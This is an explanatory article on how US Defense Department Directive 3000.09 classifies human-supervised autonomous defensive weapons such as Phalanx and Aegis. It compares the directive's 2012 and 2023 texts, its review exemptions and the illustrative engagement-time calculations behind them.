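# How DoD Directive 3000.09 treats human-supervised autonomous defensive weapons

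## The directive and the automated defenses that existed before it

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the United States Defense Department's policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revised version in January 2023. The directive sorts these weapons into classes and sets design and testing rules for all of them, but does not ban them. Most autonomous weapons must also pass an extra review by three top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review supervised weapons that defend ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The Navy had already used weapons of that kind for three decades when Carter signed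 the directive.

### Scope and purpose

A DoD directive is an internal order that sets policy and assigns duties within the department. Congress does not vote on it, and the department's leaders can rewrite or cancel it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and every other entity within the department. It does not bind the CIA or other agencies outside the department that might fly armed drones.

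The directive's text may have changed since then. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update it again. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described that update as pending.

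The 2023 text covers lethal and non-lethal weapons from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions manually guided by an operator, and mines.

The directive's stated aim is to make failures rarer and less harmful where they could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. The glossary defines failure broadly, to include software errors, human error, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen battlefield situations. The 2023 glossary explicitly rejects meeting this goal with a weapon that never fires. Risk must be kept to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. This is sensible for a ship with a missile inbound, since the ship could be sunk if it holds fire.

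The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this phrase refers to broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. News reports often misread the phrase as requiring such control.

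### Who selects the target

The directive's three classes depend on who selects the target. The sophistication of the machine has no bearing on it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide a missile to its target. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous even though nobody can call it back, because a person chose its target. The 2023 glossary gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of a specific target group, but a whole type, such as one model of tank, is too general to count.

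An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Israeli Harpy fits this definition. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it finds, and the person who launched it does not know which radar that will be. Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering weapon of this type in operation when they wrote *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security.

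An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) calls such systems "human-supervised."

The directive's glossary treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system includes supervised systems because they too can select and engage targets without further input once someone has switched them on. The operator can intervene to stop the weapon, but does not select its targets. The usual shorthand makes supervised weapons look like a separate category between semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. Scharre and Horowitz, like many others, speak of a human "in the loop" who chooses the targets, "on the loop" who monitors and can intervene, or "out of the loop" who can do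 neither. The Congressional Research Service likewise writes that the directive "contrasts" autonomous weapons with supervised ones.

The extra review is the default for autonomous weapons, so a supervised gun must undergo it unless it meets the exemption's specific terms.

A single weapon can also have more than one operating mode. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission under supervision, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. For the review, the directive's 2023 text counts a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous. The Navy's best-known defensive gun also has both.

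### Phalanx

Phalanx is a six-barreled 20-millimeter gun with its own radars and computer on the same mount. It is a ship's last layer of defense against missiles and aircraft that have got past all the others. Production began in 1978, according to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021), and the first Phalanx was installed in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea.

An engagement starts with the search radar sweeping the surroundings. When it detects an object, the computer evaluates the threat by comparing the object's track with preset criteria. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, lists speed and heading as common criteria for anti-missile weapons. If the object meets the criteria, a second radar tracks it precisely and the gun opens fire, at 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles.

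The technical novelty of Phalanx was closed-loop spotting. Its tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*. The computer can therefore measure how far the stream of fire is from the target and correct the aim while the gun is still firing. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire.

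The crew's part depends on the mode. The Navy training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* lists an automatic and a manual mode for air defense, and two control panels, one local and one remote. In manual mode the gun fires only on a sailor's command. In automatic mode the important human decision is made beforehand, when someone puts the gun in that mode and accepts that it will fire at whatever meets the criteria. The operator then watches and can override it. A later version, which the Navy first installed in 1999, added an infrared sensor for slower threats such as small boats and helicopters. It also has control stations that let operators see and identify a target before engaging it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX.

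The US Army also uses the gun on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. *Phalanx CIWS*, from the trade publication Defense Industry Daily, calls this version C-RAM or Centurion.

### Aegis

Phalanx defends one ship at close range. Aegis runs the entire air defense of a cruiser or destroyer, and the Navy built it to counter mass attacks. At the *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalled that Soviet warships and bombers could launch many anti-ship missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously, and that the Navy knew its weapons of the 1950s and 1960s could not cope. The first Aegis ship, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983.

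The system's main radar searches for targets, tracks them and helps guide missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its tracks feed a command-and-decision computer, and a weapons control system directs the ship's interceptor missiles. Crews manage these programs through what the Navy calls doctrine statements. The training text *Fire Control Systems* explains that a doctrine statement sets conditions and an automatic action for any target that meets them. For example, a crew might write one for anything that approaches low and fast from a given direction.

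Operators can therefore set how much the machine does on its own. Navy combat systems generally have manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes, and *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for Navy manuals, requires a description of each. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes how a related product, the Ship Self-Defense System, either displays a recommended engagement to the operator or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. Aegis has the same range, from a sailor approving each shot to the system launching at whatever satisfies rules the crew set in advance, while people watch the display and can halt it.

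Scharre and Horowitz classify Aegis in this last condition as a supervised autonomous weapon. They counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems, all to defend against attacks that leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

### The time budget

How little time is that? A rough calculation gives an idea. Take a ship whose radar stands 20 meters above the water, and a missile that skims in at 5 meters. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. From a height *h*, the line of sight touches the sea at a distance of √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius. With *h* in meters, the distance then comes to about 4.12√*h* kilometers. The radar and the missile each contribute one such distance:

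4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

A missile traveling at 300 meters per second is just slower than sound, and one traveling at 850 meters per second is about two and a half times as fast as sound.

| | 300 m/s | 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| Time inside a gun range of 1.5 km | 5 s | 2 s |
| Ten-second decisions that fit before impact | 9 | 3 |

These estimates assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, that no aircraft or other ship has given earlier warning, and that the missile flies straight in at a constant speed. The heights, speeds and gun range are illustrative. Phalanx's real range is classified, according to FAS. *mk-15 ciws*, from the hobbyist reference Seaforces Online, puts it at 3.6 kilometers, which would increase the gun's time to about 12 or 4 seconds, depending on the missile's speed.

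An operator who needs ten seconds to decide has time to approve a shot at a single missile, since even the faster missile is still about 19 kilometers away at that point. If eight missiles are fired at once and one operator handles them in turn, the decisions take 80 seconds. With the slower missiles, the operator gives the last approval 12 seconds before impact, when the eighth missile is less than 4 kilometers away and only a close-in weapon is likely to be of use. With the faster missiles, the operator finishes only three decisions before the other five missiles arrive.

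This result depends heavily on the assumption that each decision takes ten seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) argues that an operator with less than "at least a few seconds" can become a rubber stamp, and calls for a minimum decision time for weapons in general, with an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. At three seconds each, eight decisions take 24 seconds, which just about fits even the fast case. Three operators working in parallel at ten seconds per decision would also finish in time, but barely. Or one operator could approve the whole salvo at once. If the eight missiles form a discrete group, that might even count as selecting a "specific target group", and the weapon would stay semi-autonomous. The number of missiles alone therefore does not force a navy to let the machine select targets, but it does when the missiles are also fast, detected late, and arriving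 from several directions or in waves, so that each needs its own decision.

One Phalanx mount cannot stop a salvo of eight missiles at gun range, with or without a human in charge. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, in bursts of 60 or 100 or continuously. Firing a 60-round burst at each missile would take 6.4 seconds, even if the gun needed no time to swing between targets, and the slower missiles cross the last 1.5 kilometers in five seconds. The ship therefore has to launch its longer-range missiles early and quickly to reduce the salvo before it reaches gun range.

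An operator who sees the gun turn toward the wrong aircraft also has only those few seconds to recognize the mistake and veto the engagement. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may be unable to prevent a first wrong engagement, though they can stop the system from making more. Wrong engagements of this kind occurred in 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Whether a weapon fits the directive's definition of a supervised one therefore depends partly on how much damage it can do before anyone has time to react.

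## The 2012 rule for supervised defensive weapons

Paragraph 4.c.(2) of the 2012 directive exempts these defenses from the extra review. It allows supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets other than people "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." The weapon must be used for either "static defense of manned installations" or "onboard defense of manned platforms." A weapon must meet all of these conditions to qualify for the local-defense exemption.

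### Drafting

Paul Scharre led the working group that wrote the directive. He served in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. The department convened the group of uniformed and civilian staff in the spring of 2011, according to *US killer robot policy*, a critical essay from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

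The Pentagon was under pressure at the time to use more autonomy. Carter, while still an under secretary, had commissioned a study from the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel. The board found "material obstacles" to autonomy inside the department. It wanted the military to use autonomy "more aggressively," as the Federation of American Scientists noted the week after the directive came out.

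Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Carter recalled that he had in mind a scene in which he stood in front of news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders and told reporters that the machine did it. He wanted human judgment built into the weapons, but thought a literal "man in the loop" infeasible because such machines are meant to work faster than people and often out of contact with them.

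The original text was due to lapse after ten years unless the department renewed it, and some readers read this as a ten-year moratorium. A Pentagon spokesman told ICRAC's essayist that the expiry date was routine and the policy was "not a moratorium on anything." The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017, has no expiry date.

### The conditions

The directive gives no reasons for the individual conditions, and its glossary leaves several of them undefined. Any account of their purposes is therefore partly inference, informed by what the drafters wrote later.

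Human supervision is the rule's best-defined requirement. Operators must be able to stop an engagement even after a malfunction, and a stop command is of little use if it runs through the software that failed. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the crews of existing defenses are on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can override it at the hardware level after a malfunction or a cyberattack.

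The bar on "selecting humans as targets" limits only what the weapon aims at, so people can still die in an attack that complies with it. The glossary defines target selection as the decision that a target "is to be engaged," and a weapon that selects a piloted aircraft has selected equipment rather than a person. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a set of line-by-line notes on the revised directive, Scharre (2023) lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects that supervised weapons may attack, and considers the old and new rules the same in substance on this point. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could therefore shoot down a bomber and kill its crew without breaking this condition.

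The 2012 rule is probably meant to keep machines away from the hardest identification problem, which is telling combatants from civilians. An incoming missile can be recognized by its speed and course, but a radar track or a camera image is much weaker evidence of whether a person is a soldier or a farmer. The idea is older than the directive. ICRAC's essay describes a 2003 meeting at which Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons because they doubted that robots could make this distinction. John Canning, a Navy scientist, suggested letting machines attack equipment on their own but not people. The 2012 rule also separates equipment from people, but it is unclear whether the drafters took this from Canning.

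The directive does not define "local defense." Together with "intercept" and "attempted," the term probably limits the weapon to the area around whatever it protects, and to attacks already under way. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama, told Scharre for *Army of None* (2018) about sitting in an Israeli tank while its Trophy system automatically intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade. He then wondered about automating return fire at whoever had launched it. Returning fire would be a new attack on the shooter, very likely a person, rather than an interception, so the 2012 exemption would not cover it even though it might prevent a second shot.

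The attack must also be time-critical or a saturation attack, terms the glossary doesn't define. The exemption is evidently meant for attacks, such as a missile salvo, in which a crew that had to approve each shot would lose the ship. Kendall was an Army air defender in the Cold War. His unit never used the automatic mode of its Hawk missiles, but he could imagine an extreme situation in which a crew would have to.

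The directive sets no threshold in seconds or numbers of missiles, so whether the exemption applies depends largely on who interprets the words. A drone that flies at 150 kilometers per hour and appears on radar ten kilometers away takes four minutes to arrive, which is ample time for a person to decide. If a hundred such drones came at once, an operator who needed ten seconds per decision would be busy for almost 17 minutes. The single drone is hard to call time-critical, while the hundred look like a saturation attack, so the exemption begins to apply somewhere in between.

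Finally, the installation or platform must be "manned." The glossary doesn't define that term, but it defines an unmanned platform as one without "the human operator physically onboard," and an operator as someone who operates a weapon system. Read literally, a ship with engineers aboard but its gun's operator ashore would count as unmanned. That suggests the drafters cared more about having someone close enough to shut the weapon down than about how many people were aboard. Scharre's 2023 notes support this reading. He writes that the old rule required supervised weapons to be co-located with people who could shut them down by hand.

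The wording supports his claim better for ships than for bases. "Onboard" plainly puts the weapon on the platform. For bases, the text requires people at the installation but sets no limit on how far away the gun can be, and a gun on a hill two kilometers away could still contribute to a base's static defense. The word "static" probably also serves to limit harm, since a weapon that stays put can do harm only within its own range. The risk of a wrong engagement is also easier to accept when the alternative is a dead crew, though no drafter has given that as the reason.

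### The two approval routes

A weapon inside the exemption goes through the department's ordinary acquisition process. Under the directive, such weapons "will be considered for approval," so the department can still reject one. *Army of None* calls this process a green light and the senior review a yellow one. In 2012, two other classes also went through the ordinary process: semi-autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as radar jammers.

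Paragraph 4.d sent everything else to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, they had to confirm that the design left room for human judgment and guarded against failure and tampering. The weapon also had to finish engagements in the time its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. The reviewers needed to see plans for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they checked many of the same requirements again, this time with test results, training and a completed legal review in place. If there was an urgent military need, they could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive any requirement except the legal review.

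Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet many of the same requirements. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs rigorous testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that trained operators can understand, and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment." The services must conduct legal reviews, certify that operators are properly trained, and retest the software after each change to ensure its safety features still work. A successor to Phalanx would have to meet nearly all the substantive requirements of the senior review, but it would avoid two rounds of scrutiny by three officials outside the program.

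A critic and a defender of the directive agree that the two routes have similar requirements. ICRAC's essay describes the review's requirements as "not much more stringent" than those for any weapon, and considers that a weakness. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it exempts base and ship defenses because existing reviews already ensure their safety. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), however, Gregory Allen calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous," with 11 requirements that each take considerable evidence, and thinks the signatures alone are hard to get. These views are compatible, because a program manager can be familiar with the requirements and still dread having to prove to the country's top military officer that a weapon meets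 them.

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Kendall told Scharre that the department had never had a weapon "even remotely close to autonomously lethal." Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had even tried to put a weapon through the review, and he took this as proof of how high the hurdle was.

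The department may simply not have been building anything that needed the review, as Kendall implied, or nobody may have checked whether programs needed it. According to Scharre's 2023 notes, the acquisition process had no step for determining whether the review applied to a program. He also told Breaking Defense that the old directive never explained how to carry out a review.

The exemption from senior review was not well known. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who set requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that department policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point. Allen replied that the directive allowed the kind of autonomy Pelini thought forbidden and expressly exempted it from senior review.

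### Five cases

The table applies the 2012 conditions to five weapons, each in a mode where the machine selects the targets.

| Weapon | Operator can stop it | Selects only equipment | Intercepts an attack locally | Operator aboard or at the base | Route in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed destroyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
| Land-based Phalanx at a base | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
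| Phalanx on an uncrewed ship | Yes, by remote link | Yes | Yes | No | Senior review |
| Perimeter gun that selects people | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes | Senior review |
| Munition searching for distant radars | No | Yes | No | No | Senior review |

Phalanx on a destroyer clearly qualifies for the exemption from senior review because it is defensive and meets all the other conditions. Horowitz explains the exemption only by calling Phalanx "purely defensive," which is incomplete, since a perimeter gun is purely defensive too. Phalanx would not have needed the review even without the exemption, because the review comes before development and before fielding, and the Navy had passed both points by 1980. The exemption therefore matters mostly for later weapons.

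On land, the gun defends a base against rockets and mortar shells, which are fast and carry no people. If the Army mounted it on a crewed truck in a convoy, it would qualify under "onboard defense" instead. Scharre and Horowitz value automated missile defense partly because it can protect civilian populations, but the rule covers only installations and platforms, and a city is not obviously either.

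The exemption does not apply if the same gun is moved to an uncrewed ship, even though its radar, its software and the missiles it shoots at are unchanged. Scharre confirms in his 2023 notes that Aegis would have needed senior approval on an uncrewed vessel under the old text. The Navy could have avoided the review by having a remote operator select each target, which would have made the gun semi-autonomous. But the directive requires a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to be designed not to pick new targets if it loses communications. If an enemy jammed the link before firing, the gun could not defend its ship against any missile the operator had not already selected.

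The perimeter gun has a real counterpart in South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry robot for the border with the North. According to *Army of None*, an engineering magazine reported in 2007 that the robot had a fully automatic mode, but its manufacturer, Samsung, said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically. Under the 2012 rule, an American version would need senior review if it selected people itself, but not if a soldier selected each person. ICRAC objects in its essay that a trivial modification might be enough to let a gun that relies on a soldier's selection choose people itself. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without specific approval, but it relies on them to obey the order rather than on a technical obstacle.

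A gun that selected only vehicles could qualify for the exemption as worded. Suppose it stops trucks that race toward the gate of a base. A truck is equipment, a suicide bomber's truck is arguably a time-critical attack, and the base is manned. But the gun would usually kill the driver, who might be a frightened civilian. The exemption's conditions do not cover that danger, so it would have to be addressed through testing and the law of war.

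A munition like the Harpy meets almost none of the rule's conditions, since nobody supervises it and its targets are far from anything it might defend. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the American HARM missile, which also homes in on radars. The Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, while HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot must fire HARM at a radar already known to be there. That makes HARM semi-autonomous and exempt. A device that found and jammed the same radar without human help would also be exempt, because it would be non-lethal and non-kinetic. Kendall expected few people to object to an autonomous weapon that destroyed radars, but such a weapon would still have needed his signature.

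### Whether the rule codified Aegis and Phalanx

The directive's operative text mentions neither Aegis nor Phalanx. The claim that it made them a distinct category is based on how well its conditions fit them and on what the people involved said afterward.

Scharre's testimony is the strongest evidence because he led the drafting. *Army of None* uses Aegis as its example of the exempt defensive class and describes the policy as leaving developers free to use autonomy in line with "existing practices." In 2015 he and Horowitz described the defenses then in service in much the same terms as the rule, as human-supervised systems that protected occupied bases and vehicles and attacked objects. This match is limited evidence, since Scharre had helped write the rule and may have borrowed its vocabulary. But the Navy's manuals, which were written independently of the directive, describe the same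 features in Phalanx. Horowitz also names Phalanx as excluded from the review, though he speaks as the official behind the 2023 revision, not as a witness to the 2012 drafting.

Carter wrote in 2022 that the department would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force, although the directive he signed lets Phalanx select and shoot down a crewed aircraft. Kendall's remark that nothing had come close to autonomous lethality also conflicts with what Phalanx can do. Both men evidently meant something narrower by "autonomous" than the directive's glossary does. If anything, this supports the view that senior officials considered the old defensive systems settled and worried about autonomy in other weapons.

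Bob Work, who became Deputy Secretary in 2014, went further. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), he called the directive a description of weapons that existed in 2012 and said that new systems resembling them were exempt. The text does not support him, because it applies to the design and development of future weapons and exempts a weapon if its intended use meets the conditions, whether or not it resembles an older one. Phalanx itself loses the exemption on an uncrewed ship. A laser or an interceptor with machine-learning software could qualify even if it resembled nothing in the 2012 arsenal. The rule codified a way of using weapons that the Navy had worked out with Phalanx and Aegis.

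Even Aegis is an awkward fit for the phrase "onboard defense of manned platforms." A Phalanx defends the ship it sits on, which is plainly onboard defense, but an Aegis cruiser protects a whole carrier group and may well fire to save a carrier some miles away. Scharre nevertheless clearly regarded Aegis as exempt.

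## What the 2023 revision widened, and the update ordered in 2026

The January 2023 rewrite changed a good deal for supervised defensive weapons. It exempted some weapons that nobody is near enough to switch off by hand, and others that protect vessels with nobody aboard. The Pentagon played down the rewrite. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published on a department website, said the core was unchanged, and Horowitz called the rewrite "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023). Those descriptions are fair for most weapons.

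### The wording

The Department of Defense kept the local-defense exemption as paragraph 1.2.d.(2) and added a second exemption directly after it.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Weapons "may be used" | Senior review "is not required" | Clearer |
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | Little or none |
| Targets | "With the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" | Little or none |
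| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | Static defense of installations with personnel, even if the weapon is elsewhere | Wider |
| Crewed platforms | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" | Wider |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Separate exemption, paragraph 1.2.d.(3) | Wider |

The first three changes are mostly editorial. "May be used" sounded like permission to use a weapon, although the paragraph only determined which approval route the weapon took. "Materiel" is the US military's word for equipment. If anything, it is slightly narrower than "not humans," since a building is neither a person nor equipment, but the difference matters little for air-defense guns because there is little reason to fire them at buildings.

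Under the 2012 glossary, a ship with engineers aboard but its gun's operator ashore arguably counted as unmanned. The 2023 revision replaced "manned" with "onboard personnel", and since that ship clearly has personnel aboard, its gun now qualifies.

### Networked defense

The directive doesn't define "networked defense." The term evidently means that a data link connects the weapon to the base or ship it protects, so the weapon can be elsewhere. An air base could put its interceptors on a hill 15 kilometers away, or a destroyer could use a launcher on an uncrewed boat sailing ahead of it. The new wording also suits Aegis better than "onboard" did, since a cruiser that protects a whole carrier group can easily be part of a networked defense.

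The defense must still be "local," even though the weapon need not be. The directive sets no distance for what counts as local. Interceptors 15 kilometers from a base that shoot at missiles heading for it seem to qualify. A battery 300 kilometers away along the missiles' route is much harder to call local, however good its data link.

Scharre regards the change as a real expansion because nobody has to be close enough any more to shut the weapon down by hand. A distant operator has to rely on the link, and it is most serious if the link fails altogether or if the fault is in the electronics that receive the stop command. The delay added by the link is a much smaller problem. Through a geostationary satellite, the picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and the stop command takes as long to get back. A Phalanx fires about 36 rounds in that half second, but the operator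 will usually need longer than that to notice a mistake.

The revision did not loosen the definition of supervision to match. Operators must still be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure," and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a remote weapon is supervised only if its operators can still prevent unacceptable damage when the link goes down. A gun that stops firing when it loses contact could meet this requirement, but an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link just before the missiles arrive. A second, independent link would make this harder but not impossible.

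A looser reading requires only a stop command that works in ordinary conditions and has reasonable protection against jamming. A program office would prefer this reading because it allows a more useful weapon. The strict reading fits the glossary better, but the directive does not specify what a networked weapon must do when its link fails.

Networking does have a safety benefit, because a sensor placed forward gives earlier warning. Take the earlier example of a sea-skimming missile that a ship's radar first sees at about 28 kilometers. Put the same radar on an uncrewed boat 20 kilometers ahead, and it can detect the missile about 48 kilometers from the ship:

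| | 300 m/s | 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from the ship's own radar | 92 s | 32 s |
| Warning with the forward radar | 159 s | 56 s |
| Ten-second decisions that fit, with the forward radar | 15 | 5 |

One operator could now approve shots at eight of the slower missiles one by one with more than a minute left. With the faster missiles, the operator would still run out of time after five. A good network can therefore remove the shortage of time that justifies the exemption. The directive does not address whether an attack remains "time-critical" when better sensors would have given the crew time to decide.

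### Uncrewed vehicles and vessels

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts from senior review supervised weapons that attack only equipment and are used for "defending operationally deployed" vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous. This changes the result for only one of the five cases considered under the 2012 rule. Phalanx on an uncrewed ship would have needed senior review, but now goes through the ordinary approval process. Scharre similarly says the Navy could now put Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

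He also found it odd that the new paragraph doesn't restrict weapons to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, as the directive still does for crewed ships and bases. The weapon must be defending the vessel, but the attack need not be fast, massed or already under way.

Suppose a crewed patrol boat approaches at 20 knots from eight kilometers away. It will take about 13 minutes to arrive, so a person has ample time to decide. A gun designed to select such boats by itself would fall outside the exemption on a crewed destroyer, because a lone slow boat is neither a time-critical nor a saturation attack. The same gun would qualify on an uncrewed vessel. The boat counts as equipment, even though the gun would probably kill the people in it. The Pentagon therefore gives crewed ships a narrower exemption than uncrewed ones, although the case for accepting a risk of wrong engagements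 is much stronger when a crew's lives depend on the gun.

The directive gives no reason for this. The drafters may have been thinking of capture, since an empty vessel has no sailors to fight off a slow boat that comes to seize it. But a remote operator with 13 minutes could select the boat as the target, which would make the gun semi-autonomous and exempt anyway. The omission may also have been an oversight, but whatever the reason, the paragraph as written is broad.

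The new paragraph's breadth depends on the word "defending." It does not require the weapon to be on the vessel it protects, and "vehicles" could include aircraft. For example, a loitering munition might fly ahead of a group of drones and destroy any radar that might guide missiles against them, while an operator watches and can call it off. A program office could argue that the munition is defending the drones. But it seems more accurate to say that the munition is attacking air defenses, since on the program office's reading almost any attack on an enemy's weapons would count as defense. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) avoids this problem with the word "intercept," which the new paragraph lacks.

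The 2023 text also drops the sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after losing communications. Most of that sentence's effect remains, because a weapon can now use the semi-autonomous exemption only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system." A drone programmed to choose its own targets once an enemy jams it has such a mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption covered it. On the strict reading of supervision, neither defensive exemption would, because nobody can stop a drone that has lost contact.

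The protection is still somewhat weaker than before, because the new condition concerns what the weapon's designers intend rather than what the weapon must not do. If a software fault made a jammed drone start choosing targets, that would not be an intended mode, so only the general duty to minimize failures would cover it.

### Closing the gaps in the review

In other respects the rewrite is stricter, and it adds the step that the acquisition process had lacked. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must now ensure that the department's acquisition guidance requires programs to document any finding that a weapon is exempt. Programs should do this before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares it to adding a box to check.

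Calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from the second finding, because the glossary defines fielding as placing a weapon into operational use by any acquisition approach, including prototyping. An experimental gun that the Army sends to defend a base overseas would count as fielded.

But the directive doesn't specify who must make the finding, and it doesn't require the department to publish it. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. An outsider is therefore unlikely to learn that a program has classed its gun as exempt, let alone why.

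A military service or defense agency that is unsure whether a weapon needs the senior reviewers' approval can ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice, though services are not required to ask. The group also supports the reviewers. Its members represent the policy, acquisition and research under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff.

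The directive also grew from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count, and one of the new pages is a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart is less precise than the text it illustrates. Its question about crewed platforms and bases omits "local," and its question about uncrewed ones omits "operationally deployed." A program manager who relied on the chart alone could conclude that a weapon was exempt when the full text left room for doubt. The text should prevail, since the chart is only meant to help with the decision.

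Weapons with more than one mode also face a clearer rule. Scharre writes in his note on the semi-autonomous exemption that if a weapon has an autonomous mode "it must be reviewed," and he names Aegis and Patriot as systems with varying levels of autonomy. He later explains that the Navy can put a supervised Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. These remarks are consistent if the first is only about the semi-autonomous exemption and does not mean that both systems need senior review. A mode in which sailors approve each shot does not exempt Aegis from that review. The Navy has to show that the automatic mode meets the conditions for supervised defense, which it can do for a crewed ship under missile attack.

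A Patriot battery that guards an air base fits the exemption, but one that guards a city may not. The Army fielded Patriot long before the directive existed, so the distinction would matter mainly for new versions.

The 2023 text has explicit rules for new versions. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another one if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A modified autonomous weapon based on a system that never went through the review needs one unless its intended use is exempt. Without that exemption, even a modified version of Phalanx or Aegis with an automatic mode would have to go to the senior officials.

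However, the list of changes that trigger a new review does not apply to exempt weapons. The Navy could replace Phalanx's preset criteria for speed and heading with a neural network trained on radar tracks, and the gun would remain exempt as long as its use stayed within the conditions. The new software would still have to pass testing. I think this exemption is the biggest limit on the tightening, because it depends on how the Navy uses the gun even when new software changes how the gun selects targets.

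Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements, which the 2023 text expands. A weapon must now complete its engagements within a geographic area, as well as a period of time, that matches what its commander and operator intended. Its technology must be transparent and explainable to the people who work with it, and any AI must follow the department's ethical principles, which include being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But Scharre points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to provide "sufficient confidence," a softer standard.

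### The waiver

The 2012 waiver for urgent military need still required a legal review. The 2023 waiver covers all the requirements of the senior review, including the legal ones.

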